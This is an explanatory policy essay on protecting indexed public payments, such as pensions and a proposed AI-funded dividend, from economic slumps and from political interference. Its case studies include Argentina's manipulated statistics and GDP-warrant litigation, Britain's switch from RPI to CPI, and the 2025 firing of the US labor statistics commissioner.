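German pensions can't fall in euros. When a cut is skipped, Germany halves later increases until it has made up for the cut, so pensioners get something each year instead of a long freeze. But a law suspended this catch-up factor from 2019, just before the pandemic, so pensions could still rise but skipped cuts were no longer recovered (Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations, 2025). Germany's labor ministry proposed ending the suspension in 2022, according to *New Pension Insurance Catch-Up Factor* (Schätzlein, 2022), and parliament did so that summer.

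### Whether payments should fall in a slump

There is a reasonable case for letting payments fall when output falls, since a payment that can only rise isn't really a share of output. If output drops by 4 percent and the payment doesn't, somebody else has to give up more, usually taxpayers whose own incomes have fallen.

*Propagation and Smoothing of Shocks in Alternative Social Security Systems* (Auerbach, Kueng and colleagues, 2018) provides some support for this. The paper uses a model economy with people of every age to compare how different pension systems spread shocks to productivity, birth rates, life expectancy and migration across generations. Productivity shocks mattered most, and no system spread them very well. Among versions of the US system, the one that adjusted only benefits did best, because such shocks affect retirees less directly than workers. The Swedish system did rather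 poorly, even though it was the only one with a buffer fund.

This is much weaker evidence about a payment to people of working age. A retiree in the model loses little directly when productivity drops, but someone who has just been laid off has lost most of their income. Auerbach and colleagues treat everyone born in the same year as identical apart from when they die, so they can't compare a person who keeps a job with one who loses it. They also leave out saving for emergencies. A cut during a slump comes when people who depend on the payment need it most, and it reduces their spending at local businesses when sales are already weak.

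A reserve can largely resolve this conflict. The government dedicates a fixed share of output to the program, pays out slightly less than that in good years, and uses the savings to keep payments steady in a slump. For example, it could dedicate 10 percent of output in the boom-and-slump path and pay out 97 percent of that.

| | Dedicated revenue | Payment | Reserve at year-end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
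| Year 5 (peak) | 13.38 | 12.98 | 1.79 |
| Year 6 (slump) | 12.85 | 12.98 | 1.66 |
| Year 7 (slump) | 12.33 | 12.98 | 1.01 |
| Year 8 (recovery at 2%) | 12.58 | 12.98 | 0.61 |
| Year 9 | 12.83 | 12.98 | 0.46 |

Recipients give up 3 percent of the payment during the boom and in return avoid any cut. The reserve never needs to be larger than about 14 percent of a year's payments. (These figures leave out interest.)

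The result depends on the boom coming first. If output fell after only one good year, the reserve would run out in the second year of the slump. The government should therefore put money into the reserve at the start or let the program borrow. A national government that can borrow cheaply could do without a separate reserve, as long as the law commits it to repaying the debt in good years.

The reserve also shouldn't hold shares, which would probably lose value in the same slump. Long-term bonds aren't entirely safe either. Of the four scenarios tested by the managers of Norway's fund, these bonds gain value in the AI scenario but lose value in the other three. Short-term government debt earns less, but the money will be there when the program needs it.

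No reserve can maintain a payment forever if output doesn't recover. The law should specify what happens when the reserve runs out, for example that the payment falls by at most 3 percent a year until it matches revenue. Recipients would then have some warning, and the government wouldn't have to decide on a large cut in the middle of a crisis.

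## Protecting the index and the formula from political interference

Even a well-tested formula can fail if a government doesn't want to pay the amount it gives. Interference can take four forms:

- falsifying the statistic that the payment follows;
- redefining it, by changing how statisticians calculate it or by switching to another index;
- changing the formula's parameters, such as a cap or a weight;
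- refusing to pay.

Falsifying the index, redefining it, and capping the payment each call for a different defense. An independent statistical agency can prevent falsified figures, but it can't stop a legislature from openly capping the payment. Redefinition is the hardest to judge because honest statisticians also have to change their methods sometimes.

### Argentina

Argentina has experienced all four since 2007. Early that year, the government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute, and official inflation fell far below the price increases shoppers were seeing. The economist Alberto Cavallo checked the official figures by collecting online supermarket prices between October 2007 and March 2011. These prices rose by about 20 percent a year, compared with about 8 percent in the official index. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and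 Venezuela, the same method gave results close to official inflation, so the method probably doesn't explain the gap in Argentina.

A payment linked to the official index would have lost roughly 30 percent of its purchasing power in those three and a half years. Holders of inflation-linked government bonds did lose money this way. Pensioners were better protected because from 2009 pensions followed wages and tax revenue, and tax revenue is hard to fake because the government has to have the money.

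Argentina's Congress replaced the pension formula in 2017, suspended the new one in 2019 and adopted a third at the end of 2020. President Javier Milei replaced that one by decree in 2024.

#### The growth-linked securities

In 2005 and 2010 Argentina gave new bonds to creditors who accepted large losses on its defaulted debt. Some creditors thought the economy would grow faster than the government's long-term forecast of 3 percent a year, so Argentina added securities that would pay them extra if it did. The contract included a table of expected GDP for every year to 2034. Argentina owed a payment for a given year only if:

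- real GDP was higher than the figure in the table;
- real GDP had grown faster than the table's figure, which for 2013 meant more than 3.22 percent;
- total payments stayed within 48 percent of the securities' face value.

The payment depended on 5 percent of the amount by which GDP, in current prices, exceeded the expected level.

The table was in 1993 prices. In March 2014 INDEC switched to 2004 prices and updated its methods, and growth for 2013 came out at 2.93 percent. The government had budgeted for a payment but decided it owed nothing.

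The contract provided for a change of base year. It adjusted the table's figure for each year by multiplying it by

GDP in 2004 prices ÷ GDP in 1993 prices

Argentina applied the 2012 value of this ratio to every later year. That raised the whole table by the same percentage and left the required growth at 3.22 percent. Four investment firms argued that each year needed its own ratio. The ratio was lower in 2013 than in 2012, so on their reading the required growth was much lower too.

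| Billions of pesos | 2012 | 2013 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected GDP, 1993 prices | 361 | 373 | 3.22% |
| Actual GDP, 1993 prices | 468 | 491 | 4.91% |
| Actual GDP, 2004 prices | 844 | 869 | 2.93% |
| Expected GDP, adjusted by each year's ratio | 651 | 659 | 1.26% |

In April 2023, the High Court in London ruled for the investors in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (Picken, 2023). Growth of 2.93 percent exceeded the 1.26 percent required for payment, so Argentina owed all holders of the euro securities about €1.33 billion, including €643 million to the four firms, plus interest.

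On the investors' reading, the new GDP figures appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out, so the test is whether growth in the old series (4.91 percent) was above the original requirement (3.22 percent). A new base year can therefore never change whether a payment is due. But Argentina has to keep calculating GDP by its 1993 methods until the securities expire, and Picken ordered it to do so. Argentina told the court that it had destroyed the data needed to finish the old series for 2013, so Picken accepted an estimate for the last quarter based on INDEC's monthly index of economic activity.

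The investors also accused Argentina of acting in bad faith, but Picken didn't decide that question. There were good reasons for the new base year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had demanded it because it thought the old series overstated GDP, and in February 2013 it formally censured Argentina over both its inflation and its GDP data. Popplewell (2024) noted in the appeal judgment, *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor*, that a country is largely free to choose how it estimates GDP and when it adopts a new base year. A government can therefore make a defensible improvement to a statistic at a time that saves it a billion euros, and outsiders may never learn which motive mattered more.

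#### After the judgment

Argentina lost its appeal in June 2024, and the UK Supreme Court then refused to hear the case, the Buenos Aires Times reports in *Milei officials rage at opponents as UK court rules against Argentina*. The investors collected about €314 million from a bank guarantee that Argentina had provided in order to appeal. About €1.6 billion, including interest, was still unpaid in March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026).

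El Cronista reports that a London court has ordered Argentina to disclose its foreign bank accounts and energy contracts so that the investors can look for assets to seize. In a parallel American case, a judge ruled for Argentina. The London dispute was still open in June 2026, when *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* (Maza, 2026) reported that Argentina had settled with two other creditors.

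INDEC published GDP in 1993 prices again, as the court had ordered. But the investors object in Palladian Partners' *Application Notice* (2026) that the new figure for 2013 is over 12.5 percent below the one the court had accepted. Compared with the original figure for 2012, it implies that the economy shrank by more than 8 percent in 2013, a recession that never happened. Argentina has refused to release INDEC's working files and defends the new figures as the most accurate available. If the new figures are right, Argentina owes nothing for 2014 to 2024. The investors claim another €1.58 billion for 2017, 2021 and 2022.

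### Britain's change of price index

In April 2011 the British government began raising many benefits, tax credits and public-sector pensions in line with the Consumer Prices Index (CPI). Until then they had followed the Retail Prices Index (RPI) or a close variant of it. The RPI had risen by 4.6 percent in the year to September 2010 and the CPI by 3.1 percent, so a benefit of £100 a week went up to £103.10 instead of £104.60. The Treasury expected to save £1.2 billion in the first year and £5.8 billion in the fourth, as the smaller increases compounded.

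The technical case for the switch was strong. For some goods, the RPI takes a simple average of percentage price changes, which tends to overstate inflation when prices fluctuate. Suppose one shop raises the price of a shirt from £20 to £25, and another cuts it from £25 to £20. The simple average of +25 percent and −20 percent is a 2.5 percent increase. If both shops return to their original prices the next year, the average shows another 2.5 percent increase. The index is then up about 5 percent, although every price is back where it started. The CPI mostly uses a geometric average, which shows no change in either year. In 2013 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the RPI's status as an official National Statistic.

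But the government went on using the RPI for student loan interest and regulated rail fares, where a higher index meant people paid more. A House of Lords committee called this "index shopping." There was good reason to use the better index for benefits, and it applied equally to loan interest and rail fares.

Ministers didn't need a new law to make the switch, because the existing one let them estimate the general level of prices in whatever way they thought fit. Trade unions challenged the change in court and lost.

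Some bondholders had much better protection than people on benefits. Their inflation-linked government bonds came with a clause against harmful changes to the RPI, and the last of these bonds matures in 2030. In November 2020 the government announced that the RPI would adopt the methods of a version of the CPI, but only from February 2030. This gave bondholders more than nine years' notice, compared with the less than ten months that people on benefits had got.

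### Pressure on a statistical agency

On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also lowered its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged.

William Beach, whom Trump appointed to lead the bureau during his first term, called the dismissal groundless. The bureau revises its job figures every month because many employers answer its survey late. Career staff prepare the estimates, and the commissioner sees them only when they are essentially finished.

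The bureau kept publishing bad news. In September, under an acting commissioner, it estimated that there had been 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than it had reported. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau from the conservative Heritage Foundation, but withdrew the nomination at the end of September. In January 2026 he chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau.

There is no public evidence that anyone changed a figure because of the dismissal. But staff may hesitate to make judgments that could displease the president, or people may stop believing accurate figures. The law gives the commissioner a four-year term but doesn't stop the president from ending it early. An administration can also weaken an agency by underfunding it. In 2025 the bureau stopped collecting consumer prices in three cities because it was short of staff.

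A large indexed transfer would make the bureau's figures more tempting to manipulate. If 270 million adults received $500 a month, understating the index by 1 percent would save the government about $16 billion a year.

### Pressure to pay more, and lobbying to pay less

Governments also have reasons to pay too much. In October 1972, about a month before the presidential election, Social Security recipients got a 20 percent increase and a notice that President Nixon had signed it into law. The payroll tax went up in January, after the election. Alaska has also made energy payments in election years, and Germany's parliament has extended its pension floor.

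An index reduces the need for legislators to raise the payment themselves, but they can always do so. The law can at least exclude one-time additions from the base amount, so that later increases don't build on them.

A government can save money on price-linked payments by understating inflation, but exaggerating growth increases what it owes under an output-linked rule. Argentina may have increased its own payments this way. Popplewell notes that GDP growth for 2008 was 6.76 percent in the old series and would have been 3.10 percent in the new one. The contract required 3.30 percent growth for a payment for that year. Argentina would have owed nothing for 2008 if INDEC had already been using the new series and the government's reading of the contract was correct.

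Growiec and colleagues expect the companies and investors who fund the transfer to want it to grow more slowly. They can slow it without openly attacking the payment, for example by lobbying Congress to index it to prices instead of output per person. If output per person grows 2 percent a year faster than prices, recipients of a $500 monthly payment would lose $10 a month in the first year, and few would notice. After twenty years, the payment would be a third smaller than if it had stayed indexed to output per person. The companies know how much they stand to gain, but each recipient loses too little at first to organize against the change.

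AI investors and executives already spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political group they fund, raised over $100 million and chose Alex Bores as its first target. It objected to a state AI safety bill he had sponsored, not to the AI dividend. A dividend funded by AI companies would give such groups a more direct reason to spend.

### What each defense can do

| Defense | Falsified statistic | Redefined statistic | Changed parameters | Refusal to pay |
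| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent agency | Strong | Weak | None | None |
| Fixed method with a fallback index | Some | Strong | None | None |
| Published code and data | Some | Some | None | None |
| Outside certification | Strong | Some | None | None |
| Advance notice | None | Some | Some | None |
| Constitution or contract | Weak | Some | Strong | Some |

#### An independent agency

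An agency's independence depends mostly on who can fire its head, who controls its budget and who sees its figures early. The law can limit dismissal to cases of misconduct and set the budget several years ahead. Britain's Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers early access to its figures in 2017. In the United States, courts might strike down limits on dismissal, because the Supreme Court has been expanding the president's power to remove officials.

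Independence wouldn't have prevented Britain's switch to the CPI. The statisticians calculated both indexes properly, and ministers chose between them.

#### A fixed method and a fallback

The law should name the exact statistical series, because naming only "inflation" or "GDP" lets the government choose the series later. It should also specify what happens if the statistical agency changes the series, publishes it late or stops publishing it.

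The US Treasury has such a rule for its inflation-linked bonds, and it needed the rule for October 2025, when the government shutdown also left the bureau without a price index. The rule assumes that prices go on rising at the average monthly rate of the previous year:

October index = September 2025 index × (September 2025 index ÷ September 2024 index)^(1/12)

This gave 324.800 × (324.800 ÷ 315.301)^(1/12) = 325.604. Nobody had to negotiate a replacement while the shutdown was going on.

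If the index fails for longer, the law needs a fallback from a different source. If the payment follows output per person, the fallback could be total income reported to the tax authorities, divided by the population. A change in tax law can move this figure, but someone who falsified GDP would have to falsify tax records as well to manipulate the payment.

Freezing the method forever, as Argentina's contract in effect does, is a poor solution because statisticians can't measure an economy full of AI services well with methods designed for 1993. The law can instead link the old and new series by using the new series' growth rate after the change and leaving earlier payments alone. Argentina wanted to do something close to this, which cost investors their entire payment for 2013 because it depended on a threshold. If the payment had grown in line with real GDP, switching series would have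 reduced it by less than 2 percent. Avoiding thresholds therefore also helps protect payments from political interference.

#### Published code and data

The government can publish the formula as a short program, together with the figures it uses, so that anyone can check the payment. This exposes arithmetic errors and unannounced changes to the formula, but not false figures. INDEC has described its new method for the old GDP series, but outsiders can't reproduce the results without the working files.

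Independent researchers need access to the underlying data, under rules that protect the people and companies in it. They also need the freedom to publish rival estimates. In 2011 Argentina fined private consultancies for publishing inflation figures higher than the official ones. Opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, began announcing an average of the private estimates instead.

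#### Outside certification

The IMF acted as an outside inspector in Argentina, but it didn't censure the country until six years after the interference began. It lifted the censure in 2016, after a new government had rebuilt the statistics.

A certifier for a transfer needs a deadline, and its rejection of a figure needs an automatic consequence. For example, a national audit office or a panel of foreign statisticians could have 60 days to reject a figure, and a rejection would switch the payment to the fallback index. The government shouldn't be able to appoint the whole panel, or it could control the certifier as easily as the statistical agency. The certifier would also need to examine how the agency collects its data, since the published totals may look consistent even if the data were manipulated.

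#### Advance notice

The law can require the government to announce any change to the index or formula two years ahead, along with an estimate of its effect on payments. This gives people time to object, plan or vote. New Zealand's National Party came close to this standard when it promised before the 2023 election to restore the price link, but Parliament then changed the law within months.

A strict notice period would make it hard for a government to respond to an emergency. With one in place, Britain could not have suspended the earnings part of its triple lock in time to avoid passing on a misleading 8.3 percent rise in earnings. An exception for emergencies should expire after a year and state whether recipients will get the missed increase later.

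#### A constitution or a contract

A constitution can protect one part of a transfer scheme and leave other parts open to political change. Brazil's constitution guarantees that pensions and the BPC benefit are at least the minimum wage, but an ordinary law sets the formula for raising that wage, so Congress could cap the real increases without amending the constitution. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of its fund but not the dividend, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2017.

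Without protection for the index and the formula, recipients have few legal rights against a legislature that changes them. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that workers have no property right to future Social Security benefits, because Congress had kept the power to change the program.

A contract offers stronger protection in theory, but investors who had one with Argentina won in court and are still owed most of the money. They had expensive lawyers and could pursue Argentina's assets abroad, advantages that a citizen trying to collect $500 a month from their own government would not have.

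### Whether future legislatures should be bound

Critics of strong protection argue that today's legislators have no right to decide how people will spend public money in 2060. Voters then may face a war, a pandemic or an economy that nobody now imagines, and they may prefer better hospitals to larger payments. A legislature can also make mistakes. Congress adopted a flawed Social Security formula in 1972 and repaired it with an ordinary law in 1977, which it could not have done if the formula had been in the US Constitution.

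Defenders of strong protection can answer that a transfer linked to AI is a special case. If labor's share of income falls, owners of capital will have more money to spend on politics just as everyone else comes to depend on the payment. If a simple majority can cut the payment, legislators may then face the most pressure to cut it when people need it most.

Political interference is a serious worry, but it doesn't justify putting the whole formula into a constitution. Requiring a two-thirds majority for any change would also let a minority block increases. If the original payment turned out to be far too small, the companies funding it would need just over a third of the votes to keep it that way.

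The democratic objection also applies more strongly to some of the four kinds of interference than to others. Voters can't hold anyone responsible for a statistic they don't know is false, so protecting the agency and the data strengthens democratic control. So does a rule that makes the government pay what current law requires until the legislature openly changes it. The caps, weights and size of the payment are ordinary political choices, so a legislature should need only a public vote, a published estimate of the effects and reasonable notice to change them.

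The original law can also include a way to end the indexing. Greece's growth-linked securities gave the government the right to buy them back at a price set by the contract. Cleary Gottlieb's *Greece Secures Landmark Ruling in €62 Billion GDP-Linked Securities Case* (2026) reports that an English court upheld this in 2026. A transfer law could similarly let a simple majority end the indexing after two years' notice, with payments continuing under the old formula until then. A government that wanted to stop sharing the gains could then do so lawfully and would have less reason to tamper with the figures.
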